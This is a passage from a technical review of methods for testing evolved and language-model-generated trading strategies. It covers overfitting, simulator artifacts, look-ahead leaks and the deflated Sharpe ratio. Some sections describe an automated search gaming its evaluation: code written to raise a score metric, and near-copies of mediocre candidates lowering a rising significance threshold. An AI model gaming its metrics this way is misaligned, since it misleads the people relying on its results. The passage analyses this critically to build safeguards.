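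Miles and Smith tried a much larger search on 24 American stocks, with 50,000 rules per generation instead of 500. They ran ten searches of 50 generations for each stock and year. Their rules could also put any fraction of the investor's money into the stock, instead of all or none of it. In tests covering 1985 to 2005, the rules still did not generally beat holding the stocks.

This makes a weak search a less plausible explanation but does not rule it out, because 25 million trials per stock and year also create far more chances for lucky results.

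A pattern that has disappeared needs a different remedy from one that never existed. Adding older data helps reduce overfitting, but if the market has changed, the search may find patterns that no longer hold.

One case in the S&P 500 study is hard to classify. The rules evolved on data from 1929–35 and 1969–75, periods that included heavy losses on stocks, owned the index on only about a tenth of the days in their test periods. They missed most of the later rise and trailed the index by 3.4 and 4.4 percent a year. Staying out of stocks had been profitable during the slumps, so the rules were consistent with their training data, but data from one slump isn't enough to establish whether slumps are normal.

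### Random trading, random search and shuffled data

Chen and Navet (2007), in *Failure of Genetic-Programming Induced Trading Strategies*, complain that researchers whose evolved rules fail usually suggest improvements to the search without asking whether there was anything to find. They propose first running what they call pretests, which take little effort.

One test compares the evolved rules with "lottery trading", which decides at random when to buy and sell but makes about as many trades and spends about as much time in the market. Without this matching, evolved rules could win just by trading less, which lowers their costs, or by owning more shares in a rising market. The usual comparison with holding the index has a similar weakness, because the result depends heavily on the direction of the market. Holding is the best possible strategy when the market rises steadily and the worst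 when it falls steadily.

A second pretest replaces evolution with random search. The computer generates as many different rules as the evolutionary search scored, without recombining successful ones, and chooses among them using the same training and selection periods. If evolution does no better than random search on held-out data, recombination has added nothing useful.

Chen and Navet interpret the two tests together. There is probably something to learn if both the evolved rules and the best random rules beat lottery trading, and probably nothing if neither does. If only the random rules beat it, evolution has made the rules worse, perhaps by overfitting.

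They also describe an older test, which they credit to M. A. Kaboudan, that runs a search on the real data and again on the same data in shuffled order. Shuffling keeps the values but destroys any pattern in their order. If the search predicts the shuffled data as well as the real data, its score does not depend on a pattern in the order.

One has to shuffle returns rather than prices, because even the last-price forecast would do far better on real prices than on shuffled ones.

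| Evolved rules do better than | What this rules out | What it does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random trading with similar activity | A gain from market exposure or low trading costs alone | A lucky test period |
| The best of equally many random rules | A gain that comes only from choosing among many rules | A lucky test period |
| The same search on shuffled returns | A score that comes only from flexible rules or the spread of returns | Patterns nobody can trade on, such as the bounce between buying and selling prices |

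Shuffled data can also reveal some kinds of look-ahead. If a bug gives a formula access to the next day's return, the formula will predict shuffled returns as well as real ones.

Chen and Navet ran the two random comparisons on the main stock indices of Canada, Japan and Taiwan over three two-year test periods, counting each combination of index and period as one market. In four of the nine markets, both evolved and random rules beat lottery trading. In three, neither did, and in the other two only the evolved rules did. Evolution was significantly better than random search in three markets and never significantly worse. Chen and Navet suggest that their program may have been able to exploit only simple patterns.

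The verdicts mostly agreed with results from a separately written program, which did well in the four markets where there seemed to be something to learn and in one of the three where there seemed to be nothing. But rules can beat a random trader and still trail the index. In two of the four promising markets, the evolved rules returned 5 percent and −4 percent while the index gained more than 30 percent.

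A more basic problem with the statistical tests, and with the figure of 28 for the dollar–mark rules, is that the runs all share the same price data. Chen and Navet compared 50 runs of evolution with 100 random traders on the same two years of prices. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how the search performs in those two years, but no information about other years. If a pattern happened to continue from the search data into the test data, it would help all 50 runs at once.

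The pretests also compare results on the test period, so anyone who uses them to decide whether to improve a search will need a new test period afterwards.

### Simpler rules and a score that counts good years

Mukund Seshadri and his adviser Lee Becker, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, thought the S&P 500 rules had failed partly because they were too complicated. In *Comprehensibility, Overfitting and Co-Evolution in Genetic Programming for Technical Trading Rules* (2003), Seshadri reports rules that turned $1,000 into more than holding the index would have. The search used monthly data from 1960 to 1990 and the test covered 1991 to 2002, with a cost of 0.5 percent for each purchase or sale.

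Seshadri removed arithmetic from the rule language. The new rules could only compare indicators that traders already used, such as moving averages, previous highs and lows, and trend lines. He also introduced a penalty for complexity:

penalised score = final amount × 5 / max(depth, 5)

Depth is the number of levels in the tree, so a tree with ten levels must earn twice as much as one with five to get the same score.

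A later experiment scored each rule by the number of years in which it did at least as well as both the index and Treasury bills, instead of by the final amount, so a rule could no longer get a high score from a few exceptional years. Another experiment used this score to evolve pairs of rules, one for buying and one for selling.

| Ten runs each | Average final amount, search data | Average final amount, test | Runs that beat the index in the test |
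|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the index | $5,457 | $2,638 | – |
| No penalty | $17,126 | $2,141 | 2 |
| Complexity penalty | $11,269 | $2,812 | 6 |
| Penalty, counting good years | $7,443 | $2,977 | 8 |
| The same, with paired rules | $14,521 | $3,142 | 10 |

The comparison between runs with and without the penalty is the most informative because both sets started from the same random rules. Without the penalty, the trees averaged 343 nodes and made three times as much as the index on the search data, but less than the index in the test. With the penalty, they averaged 10 nodes, made less on the search data and did better in the test. We would expect this if the penalty reduced overfitting.

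It is less clear that the penalised rules could beat the index. Four of the ten runs found the same three-node rule, which made $3,377 in the test. Counting each distinct rule once leaves seven rules with an average of $2,570, slightly less than the index made. Keeping only the rule that scored highest on the search data would also have done worse than the index, because that rule made $15,078 on the search data but finished the test with only $2,096.

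Seshadri proposed counting good years after noticing that some rules with higher returns on the search data had lower returns in the test. All the experiments used the same test period, so it was no longer an independent test for the later rules. The runs that counted good years also lasted 150 generations instead of 100, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the new score.

All ten runs of the paired rules beat the index, and Seshadri reports a significance of 99 percent, but that figure again measures variation between runs on one history. The rules' average final amount corresponds to 10.0 percent a year, compared with 8.4 percent for the index. If the yearly difference between a rule and the index had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an assumed but plausible figure, the standard error over 12 years would be 2.9 points, nearly twice the observed advantage.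 Including dividends, which the data omit, would have reduced that advantage somewhat.

The thesis gives some support to the idea that complexity made the earlier rules overfit, but it does not overturn Allen and Karjalainen's result. It changed the rule language, years, trading frequency and score all at once, and tested the rules in only one period instead of ten.

*Evolutionary algorithms for financial trading* (Lohpetch, 2011) repeated and extended this work. The extended version beat the index fairly reliably when the rules traded monthly. With daily trading, as in the original S&P 500 study, it could still beat the index, but its success depended much more on market conditions. Lohpetch attributes reliable success mainly to infrequent trading, along with a well-designed rule language and a separate period for choosing among rules. If that is right, much of the improvement came from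 trading less often, which the new fitness function did not require.

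## Bitcoin strategies evolved with language models

Lohpetch's evolved rules did best when they traded once a month. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved strategies that can trade Bitcoin every minute, with language models writing the changes. They report large gains on held-out prices and conclude that the search amounted to real research rather than the selection of lucky strategies. Their evidence against luck is fairly good, but it cannot show whether the strategies improved at trading or only at exploiting the simulator.

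### Rewriting a trading program

Physicists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison first used MadEvolve to improve algorithms in cosmology. MadEvolve works much like AlphaEvolve. The user marks the blocks of a program that the language models may change. The simulator and the profit calculation lie outside these blocks, so candidate programs cannot tamper with them the way programs in some earlier searches did.

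The strategies trade Bitcoin using one-minute price records. A forecasting model is fitted to prices from 2022 and 2023, and candidate strategies are scored on prices from 2024. The first 283 days of 2025 are held out. Each minute, a strategy may place one limit order, which is an order to buy or sell at a stated price or better. The simulator fills a buy order if the market price falls below the stated price during the next minute, and a sell order if the market price rises above it. The fee is 0.015 percent of the amount traded.

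Every run starts from the same baseline program. The program forecasts returns with a linear regression on three moving averages of recent returns, chooses a position proportional to the forecast, and places an order slightly away from the current price. Different runs evolve different parts of it.

### Profit and the size of trades

For most runs, the fitness function is the profit in 2024 after fees and market impact (the cost of moving the price with one's own orders). Kvasiuk and colleagues rejected the Sharpe ratio because a strategy can raise it by trading only on its strongest signals and not during noisy periods, which may leave it with little profit.

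Profit has the opposite weakness, since a strategy can raise it by trading larger amounts. The impact model limits this. It assumes that an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of the order's size, so the cost grows faster than the trade. If the baseline traded k times as much each time, it would earn

k × F − k^1.5 × I

where F is its profit before impact and I is its impact cost. In 2024, F was about $98,700 and I about $16,100. The formula peaks at about $550,000, when the baseline trades 17 times its usual amount. A search could therefore multiply the baseline's score of $82,615 by almost seven without improving any of its decisions.

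To test for this, Kvasiuk and colleagues compared each evolved strategy with the baseline scaled up to the same trading volume. The four strategies evolved for profit earned 1.4 to 4.1 times as much as the scaled baseline in 2024 and 1.2 to 2.9 times as much in 2025. Their Sharpe ratios also rose in 2025. Larger trades alone would not raise the ratio, because multiplying every gain and loss by the same number leaves it unchanged.

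| What the search could change | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 | Profit, 2024 | Profit, 2025 | Share of daily profit kept in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 4.81 | 3.82 | $83,000 | $47,000 | 73% |
| Position | 4.83 | 4.45 | $533,000 | $271,000 | 66% |
| Order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 70% |
| Position and order placement | 6.51 | 5.11 | $973,000 | $473,000 | 63% |
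| Forecast inputs, position and order placement | 8.85 | 5.65 | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 51% |
| Position and order placement, with Claude Code | 4.91 | 3.54 | $584,000 | $340,000 | 75% |

The run that evolved only the position increased the 2024 profit more than sixfold but barely changed the Sharpe ratio. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that this gain came mostly from larger positions.

The last row comes from a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent improved one strategy over 200 rounds instead of evolving a population, and it had a record of every earlier idea and its score. Its strategy earned seven times the baseline's profit in 2025 but had a lower Sharpe ratio. Scaling the baseline to the same volume would have earned about $290,000 of the $340,000, so larger trades can explain most of the improvement. Another run with a slightly different prompt raised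 the 2025 profit by only 44 percent. Kvasiuk and colleagues do not claim that either method is better.

They also limited the number of adjustable constants in each program, usually to between 15 and 20, and penalised candidates that exceeded the limit. Pilot runs without this limit had produced strategies that did very well on the 2024 prices and failed on later ones. The limit is sensible and resembles Seshadri's penalty for deep trees. But if the pilots failed on the same 2025 prices that later served as the test, those prices influenced the search and were not fully held out.

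### A better forecast that earned less

One run evolved only the inputs to the forecasting model. Its fitness function did not use profit, because the trading rules had been set up for the old forecasts and would have distorted the comparison. The score was

0.4 × R² + 0.3 × IC + 0.3 × ICIR / 5

R² is calculated here on returns over the next ten minutes. The information coefficient (IC) is here the rank correlation between forecasts and returns within each day, averaged over days. ICIR divides that average by the standard deviation of the daily values, so it rewards consistency.

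R² has the largest weight in the score but almost no influence on it, because its values are so small. The score rose from 0.085 to 0.128, with only about 2 percent of the increase coming from R² and almost three quarters from ICIR. The evolved code clips extreme input values to "stabilize ICIR", according to a comment in the code. Clipping is a common precaution in regression, so this was not necessarily a trick, but the language model evidently took the score into account when writing the code.

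After 775 candidates, the best program had 77 inputs instead of three. Its forecasts were more accurate in both years, but the trading results were mixed:

| | Baseline, 2024 | Evolved, 2024 | Baseline, 2025 | Evolved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.21% | 0.43% | 0.17% | 0.34% |
| Average daily IC | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| Profit, default settings | $82,615 | $206,898 | $46,791 | $27,842 |
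| Profit, retuned settings | $225,180 | $730,783 | $103,089 | $159,967 |
| Sharpe ratio, retuned | 8.56 | 9.35 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Largest fall from a peak, retuned | $6,774 | $13,943 | $16,782 | $87,866 |

With the default trading settings, the evolved forecaster earned 2.5 times the baseline's profit in 2024 and 40 percent less than the baseline in 2025. Explained variance had doubled in both years.

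Kvasiuk and colleagues blame the settings, which suited the baseline's smaller forecasts. In a simplified version of the code, a strategy with no position trades only if the forecast return exceeds 0.005 percent in either direction. The baseline's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.0032 percent and the evolved ones 0.0156 percent. If both follow a normal distribution, the baseline exceeds the threshold in about 12 percent of minutes and the evolved forecaster in 75 percent, often with forecasts that are small relative to its usual range.

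This can't be the full explanation, because the settings were just as unsuitable in 2024, when the evolved forecaster did well. Perhaps its many trades each earned so little that a small loss of accuracy wiped out most of the profit. The search had also chosen the inputs for their performance in 2024.

Kvasiuk and colleagues then retuned eight trading settings for each forecaster, using 120 trials on the 2024 data. The evolved forecaster then earned about $57,000 more than the baseline in 2025, reversing their earlier order. They regard this difference as the economically relevant comparison, but the two strategies had the same Sharpe ratio in 2025. The retuned baseline could therefore have earned about as much by trading larger amounts, apart from the extra impact cost. The evolved forecaster also had a much larger fall from its peak, even relative to its profit.

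Claude Code produced a more convincing forecaster. The forecaster could use at most ten inputs, and no two could have a correlation of 0.85 or more. With the default settings it lost $27,191 in 2025, but after retuning it made $235,419, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.27. Kvasiuk and colleagues think the input limits may partly explain the result.

Explained variance overstates how much this forecaster improved. It rose about fivefold in both years, but the correlation between forecasts and returns rose only from 0.077 to 0.105 in 2024 and from 0.064 to 0.097 in 2025. The baseline's 2024 forecasts were badly scaled. They explained only 0.21 percent of the variance in returns, while well-scaled forecasts with the same correlation would have explained 0.59 percent, the square of 0.077. Squared correlation, which ignores scale, only about doubled.

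### Evolving forecasts and trades together

The most ambitious run evolved the forecasting inputs and the trading rules together. It scored 743 candidates in 16 hours and refitted the forecasting model for each one. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 8.85 in 2024 and 5.65 in 2025, the highest of any evolution run in each year. Its profit was $1,854,597 in 2024 and $724,217 in 2025, which is 39 percent of the 2024 profit.

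This figure makes the drop look worse than it was, because the 2024 period has 366 days and the 2025 period only 283. The evolved strategy's daily profit fell from about $5,070 to $2,560, or 50.5 percent of its 2024 level. The baseline's daily profit also fell, from $226 to $165, or 73 percent of its 2024 level. The baseline was not chosen by a search on 2024 prices, so its decline suggests that 2025 was a worse year for this kind of trading, although some of it may be luck. The evolved strategy earned 22 times as much per day as the baseline in 2024 and 15 times as much in 2025, so it lost nearly a third of its advantage.

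Kvasiuk and colleagues also checked how the leading strategy at each stage of the search would have done in 2025. An early leader lost money, but a later candidate replaced it, and the 2025 profit mostly rose as the search continued. They argue that this profit would have stayed flat or fallen if the search had only fitted noise. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the profit is measured in dollars, and any strategy with a small real advantage earns more as its trades get larger, until impact costs outweigh the added profit.

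### Research or luck

Kvasiuk and colleagues ask whether their search was research or "p-hacking", which means trying many analyses and keeping one that looks good by chance. To estimate what luck could do, they suppose that each candidate's 2024 profit is a random draw around the baseline's profit. They calculate the highest profit to expect from K draws using the √(2 ln N) rule:

$82,600 + $17,200 × √(2 ln 335) ≈ $141,000

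The joint strategy's profit was 103 standard deviations above the baseline's, which the researchers consider overwhelming evidence against luck. The standard deviation, $17,200, is the baseline's profit divided by its Sharpe ratio. There were about 335 generations.

Every imaginary candidate in the chance model trades on the baseline's scale. Doubling all the baseline's trades would have earned about $152,000 with no new idea, which is more than the supposed limit of luck. At the joint strategy's trading volume, the baseline would have earned about $544,000, 27 standard deviations above its actual profit. The joint strategy earned 3.4 times that amount, so trade size does not explain the whole gain, but the chance model cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of better decisions.

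The same test is more informative with Sharpe ratios, which do not depend on position size. Under the same assumptions, one standard deviation of profit corresponds to one point of Sharpe ratio over the year, so the limit is 4.81 + 3.41, or about 8.2. Counting all 743 candidates raises it to 8.4. The joint strategy's 8.85 exceeds even that by only about half a point. This is only a rough check, because the search selected for profit, not Sharpe ratio.

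Even a score above this limit would not prove much. The formula gives a limit of 7.9 for the retuned baseline's 120 trials, and the baseline scored 8.56 in 2024. In 2025 it scored only 4.15, barely above the 3.82 it had with its original settings. The tuning either fitted chance patterns in 2024 or found a real pattern that later stopped working.

Kvasiuk and colleagues consider their limit conservative because their candidates are related, not independent. They are right when the candidates are near-copies, but a search that builds on its own successes can exceed such a limit, as in the example of the sixty monthly switches.

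The 2025 results are better evidence. A Sharpe ratio measured over 283 days has a standard error of about 1.1, so the joint strategy's 5.65 is about five standard errors above zero, and luck is not a plausible explanation for its profit. It is less certain that the strategy was better than the baseline. The difference of 1.8 is not large compared with the error, although the error in the difference is smaller if the two strategies tend to gain and lose on the same days. All four runs that evolved trading rules for profit improved on the baseline's Sharpe ratio in 2025, but they were tested on the same 283 days, so their results are not independent.

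The language models are another possible source of leakage. Some of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, came out after the test period had ended, so their training data may have included information about the 2025 market. Zhang found that only five of 75 trading studies combined trading costs, a control for this problem and a count of trials. *MadEvolve* includes trading costs and counts its trials, but it does not control for this leakage. The effect is probably small here, because general knowledge of 2025 would hardly help a model write a ten-minute forecast.

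### A market that exists only in the simulator

A profit can be far too large to be luck and still be unobtainable. Even the baseline is suspicious, because it uses only three moving averages of past returns yet had a Sharpe ratio of 3.82 after costs on held-out data. In forecasts of stock-index futures over similar horizons, Upadhyay's large networks could not beat a prediction of no change.

The price data may be responsible. Massive, which supplied the prices, merges trades from several exchanges, including Coinbase, Bitfinex, Bitstamp and Kraken, according to its *Crypto Overview*. Suppose Bitcoin trades steadily at $100,000 on one exchange and $100,100 on another. The merged record for each minute then has a low of $100,000 and a high of $100,100. The simulator would fill an order to buy at $100,010 and, a minute later, an order to sell at $100,090. The strategy would make $80 per bitcoin,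 less about $30 in fees, although the price had not moved on either exchange.

A trader on one exchange could not do this, because nobody on the cheaper exchange would pay $100,090 and nobody on the more expensive one would sell at $100,010. A trader with accounts on both could exploit the gap, but would need money and bitcoin on both and would compete with others doing the same.

Merged prices can also make returns look predictable. If the last trade of a minute was on the exchange with the higher price, the next recorded price is more likely to be lower, as with the bounce between bid and ask prices. Kvasiuk and colleagues attribute their high explained variance to "artificial structures" in the merged data. The 2025 prices come from the same source, so a strategy that relied on these structures would pass the held-out test.

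Kvasiuk and colleagues modeled costs with an impact model whose parameters came from yet another market, the Hyperliquid exchange. Traders there use perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the Bitcoin price and never expire.

The simulator also never fills an order partially. In *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) placed 232,897 real limit orders in Bitcoin perpetual futures on the exchange Binance. They placed orders of the smallest permitted size at the best available prices, and cancelled an order if the market moved away from it. Of these orders, 127,051 (55 percent) were filled. Orders with a better chance of being filled tended to have worse returns afterwards. A buy order is certain to be filled if the price drops through it, which gives the buyer an immediate loss, but it may go unfilled if the price rises, in which case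 the buyer misses the gain.

The MadEvolve simulator partly accounts for this. It fills a buy order only if the price falls below the order's price, so its fills tend to come with a loss. On a single exchange, a small order would probably be filled in that case. But with merged prices, the fall may have happened on another exchange, and the simulator then fills the order without the loss that would normally come with it. It also ignores how much traded at the lower price, although the orders may be as large as $100,000.

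Two results in *MadEvolve* suggest that the strategies may have benefited from these assumptions. The largest profit came from evolving order placement alone, the part of the program that depends most directly on the fill rule. The best program in that run estimates the chance of a fill at different prices and chooses the price that best balances that chance against the profit per trade. Selection fitted those estimates to simulated rather than real fills.

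The other hint is that retuning the evolved forecaster moved normal orders as close to the current price as the tuning range allowed, about ten cents away when Bitcoin costs $100,000. Kvasiuk and colleagues suggest that orders need to fill fast because the signal is strong and fades quickly. That may be right, but the same setting would also do well in a simulator that fills such orders too easily.

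Because a search selects candidates by rank, execution assumptions matter most when they change the ranking. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested 12 strategies on the same artificial prices under different rules for fills and costs. In a volatile market with two assets, the agreement between Sharpe rankings under near-ideal and more realistic rules was 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The best strategy under near-ideal rules came sixth under the more realistic ones. In a calm market the agreement was 0.82. Both figures are uncertain because each test lasted only 12 decisions. In a separate comparison of 11 strategies, the agreement rose to 0.85 with ten assets.

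Trading on an exchange is a more direct check. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested 32 AI trading methods in a backtest on 2025 prices. They then ran 14 of them with simulated money in an exchange's practice environment for three and a half months of 2026. The returns differed from a backtest over the same dates by 6 percentage points on average, but ten of the 14 methods did better in the practice environment, so a backtest can understate returns as well as overstate them.

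Change over time hurt results more. All eight machine-learning methods among the 14 made money in the 2025 backtest, but six of them lost money in 2026 and also in the 2026 backtest. In a final month of trading with real money, none of four methods beat holding Bitcoin. These methods used orders that execute immediately, so the study does not test the assumptions about limit orders.

Kvasiuk and colleagues describe their simulator as far from realistic, list the merged prices, complete fills and cost model as assumptions, and say that their results do not transfer directly to live trading. They also warn that the market could change after the test period. Yet they call their arguments against p-hacking "conclusive" and attribute the improvements to "genuine financial findings". The 2025 results support the narrower claim that most of the strategies' success in the simulator was not luck.

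### QuantEvolve

Yun, Lee and Jeon (2025), in *QuantEvolve*, similarly used language models to evolve strategies for six large American stocks and two stock-index futures. Their score adds the Sharpe ratio to a similar ratio for returns relative to a benchmark, then subtracts the size of the largest fall from a peak. Trading larger amounts does little to raise this score, since it leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged and makes the largest fall worse.

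In a three-year test from August 2022, the best stock strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.52. The best of five simple strategies, which holds less of the more volatile stocks, had 1.22. The standard error over three years is about 0.6, so the difference could easily be luck. The choice of stocks also favoured any strategy that bought them, since holding Apple, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Tesla in proportion to their size returned 99 percent. One of the language models has a version number that points to July 2025, the last month of the test, so its training data may well have shown which of these companies had done best. That information would help much more here than in minute-by-minute Bitcoin trading.

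The test data also seem to have influenced which results Yun and colleagues highlight. The 1.52 comes from the best of three versions of the search, which differ in how finely they divide strategies into groups to preserve variety. The other two versions scored 1.12 and 1.06 on the same test period. For futures, the search ran for 100 generations, but Yun and colleagues highlight the strategy from generation 20 because later, more complicated ones did worse on the test data. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.03, against 0.97 for holding the better of the two contracts. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies may suffer from "data snooping bias" and leave more rigorous testing to future work.

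## A search judged by a threshold that rises with its own trials

Kvasiuk and colleagues counted their candidates and estimated what luck could have produced, which few researchers do. Zhang found that only seven of the 75 trading studies in the audit described earlier corrected a result for the number of strategies tried. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no such correction in the 18 studies they reviewed, and they point out that repeated runs are no substitute for it.

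Eray Gençay, an independent researcher in Stuttgart, built a search that records every trial and raises the required score as trials accumulate. *What survives honest evaluation?* (August 2026) applies this correction after the search ends. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (November 2026) applies it during the search, when a search can game the threshold itself.

### One strategy after another

In both studies, a language model proposes a trading strategy, the computer backtests it, and the model receives the result before proposing the next one. As in evolution, the system varies its candidates, scores them all on the same past data and keeps the best. But it has only one leading strategy at a time, without a population, tournaments or recombination. The model can use its general knowledge of markets as well as earlier candidates to make a new proposal. To encourage variety, the prompts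 in the August study rotate through twenty hints, such as momentum or low volatility.

These differences do not remove the problem of luck, because the search still keeps the highest score, error included.

The model assembles each strategy from a fixed menu rather than writing code. The menu contains inputs, such as the return over the last 252 days, and ways to combine them and turn them into a portfolio. Most of the searches used daily prices of 453 large American stocks from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay held out 2022 to 2025. The backtest deducts commissions, spreads, the cost of borrowing shares and a market-impact cost that grows with order size, so a high score does not come from ignoring these costs.

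### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The August study's main search recorded 102 trials. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, using unusual trading volume and a measure of recent gains relative to losses. Its Sharpe ratio on the search data was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, converts such a score into a probability:

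1. Count the trials, N, and calculate the variance of their Sharpe ratios, V.
2. Calculate the deflation threshold, B = √V × K(N), where K(N) is the two-term formula for the expected best of N random draws.
3. Divide the winner's lead over the threshold by the standard error of its Sharpe ratio, and find the share of normal draws that fall below the result.

In symbols, with Φ for that share,

DSR = Φ( (SR − B) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

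Here SR and B are daily figures, T is the number of days, γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, and γ₄ is their kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. For normal returns, γ₃ is 0 and γ₄ is 3, so the square root in the denominator is almost exactly 1. For a winner above the threshold, rare large losses increase this root and reduce the result, but only if such a loss has already happened.

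For 102 trials, K(N) is 2.54. Gençay reports a threshold of 1.21, so the scores must have had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The winner scored 1.69 and the standard error over five years is 0.45, so the winner was (1.69 − 1.21) / 0.45, or about 1.07, standard errors above the threshold. About 86 percent of draws from a standard normal distribution fall below 1.07, which matches the reported deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. Gençay's cutoff was 0.95, which would have required a score of about 1.95. If this strategy had been the only one tried, the threshold would have been zero and the same score would have given a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.9999.

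The value 0.86 means that a strategy whose true ratio equals the threshold would score below 1.69 about 86 percent of the time. Reading it as an 86 percent chance that the tested strategy works is a mistake, because that chance also depends on how common good strategies are, which the formula does not include. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors.

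The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 on the held-out years. It gained 4.7 percent over four years, while holding all the stocks equally gained 40.8 percent.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Gençay also used a second statistic, which examines the selection process instead of the winner's score. If a search picks its winner on one part of the data, does that winner beat the median candidate on the rest? Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, answer this by splitting the search data in many ways:

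1. Make a table of returns with one row for each day and one column for each candidate.
2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks. With five years of data, each block has about 79 trading days.
3. Use eight blocks for selection and the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks and rank it against the others in the test blocks.
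5. Count the share of splits in which that winner lands in the bottom half. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

Bailey and colleagues tried the method on their random-walk experiment, whose best rule had scored 1.27. The probability of overfitting was 55 percent, so choosing the winner was slightly worse than choosing at random. They then added a real monthly pattern to a random walk. The best rule now scored 1.54, not much higher, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13 percent.

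In Gençay's main search, the probability of overfitting was only 0.01, yet the winner still failed on held-out data. Gençay explains that most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep its rank while earning almost nothing. Bailey and colleagues had warned that a low probability of overfitting can accompany a high chance of loss.

The 0.01 figure is probably also too low. Bailey and colleagues say that when a search uses earlier results to choose its next candidates, only the final result of each search belongs in the table, but Gençay entered every trial. Weak intermediate candidates make the winner's rank look better. The test blocks also weren't independent of the search, because the model had received scores calculated on all five years.

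In a smaller search, with 20 trials on 39 exchange-traded funds, the probability was 0.80. The winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 on the search data to −0.23 on held-out data. The high probability was a correct warning that the main search had lacked, although a high value can also occur when all the candidates are about equally good.

### A strategy that knew tomorrow's return

Both statistics account for luck, and Gençay tested whether they would also detect look-ahead. He created an input containing the next day's return and built a strategy on it by hand. The language model could not have built this strategy, because the software does not offer it that input.

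The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the search data and 51.5 on the held-out data. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, and it also passed the test for backtest overfitting.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is calculated from the strategy's returns, the number of trials and the spread of their scores. None of these shows what information the strategy had when it traded. The statistic tests whether luck could explain the score, which it could not. Even a search of independent, worthless strategies would need about 10¹³⁰⁰ trials before luck alone was likely to produce a score of 34.7 on five years of data.

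The other statistic fails for a similar reason. Tomorrow's return is as useful in the test blocks as in the selection blocks, so the strategy ranks first in both. The held-out data contain the same leak, which explains the 51.5.

A ratio of 34.7 is obviously suspicious, but most leaks are smaller. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a separate search system that tested 138 hypotheses about hourly Bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market. Only one formally passed, and it used trading volume from the period whose outcome it predicted.

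A leak can also distort how other strategies are judged. Gençay left the score of 34.7 out of the record because counting it among the 102 trials would have widened the spread of scores enough to raise the threshold from 1.21 to nearly 9. If a leak went undetected, the leaking strategy would pass, but it would raise the threshold so far that any good strategies would fail.

Gençay prevents look-ahead by restricting the model to inputs that use past and present data and by having the backtest trade one day after each signal. This works as long as the programmer has coded every available input correctly.

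The menu does not affect what the language model memorized in training, which Xu and colleagues treat as a separate threat. Gençay used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, whose training data probably covered part of the held-out period. This overlap would have helped the strategies, so it cannot explain why they failed, but it would have cast doubt on a success.

### How average candidates lower the threshold

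Bailey and colleagues warned in 2014 against using their statistic to guide a search, because selecting on any safeguard against overfitting leads to overfitting again. The November study takes up a version of this problem. After every trial, the system recalculates the threshold from all the scores so far:

B = √V × K(N)

A new strategy becomes the leader only if it beats both the previous best score and the current threshold. When the search ends, the system checks the leader against the final threshold and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the leader fails.

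Suppose the search has made N trials and the next candidate scores exactly the average. The sum of squared deviations from the average, Q, does not change. The variance was Q/(N − 1) and is now Q/N, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of

√((N − 1)/N) ≈ 1 − 1/(2N)

The extra trial also raises K. Since K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), its proportional increase is the derivative of ½ ln(ln N), which is 1/(2N ln N). Adding the two effects gives

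proportional change in B ≈ −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative once N exceeds e, or about 2.7. From the third trial on, an average candidate lowers the threshold.

With 50 trials, ln N is 3.91. The smaller spread lowers the threshold by 1.0 percent and the higher trial count raises it by 0.26 percent, so it falls by about 0.7 percent overall. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.48, as in the main August search, the threshold falls from 1.093 to 1.085.

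Adding one average candidate barely lowers the threshold, but adding thirty after trial 30 would lower it by 21 percent, from 1.00 to 0.79. At 50 trials, any candidate that scores within about 0.83 standard deviations of the average lowers the threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution, that includes nearly six candidates in ten. In an ordinary search, the other candidates raise the threshold by more than these lower it, so it drifts upwards. A search that produced mostly near-copies of mediocre strategies would lower it.

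The threshold should not fall when a search adds near-copies of a strategy, because the luck in the leader's score has not changed. The formula uses the spread of scores to estimate how noisy they are. Near-copies trade on the same days and share the same errors, so their scores lie close together and the formula underestimates the noise. A search could therefore beat the threshold by adding worthless candidates, without finding a better strategy.

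### Two defences and the incentive they leave

Gençay proposes two changes. The first is a minimum variance of 0.120, the tenth percentile of the variances observed in eight earlier searches, so the standard deviation in the formula cannot fall below 0.35. With 50 trials, the threshold then stays above 0.79 however many copies the search makes. Once the minimum takes effect, more copies only raise the threshold, because they still add to N.

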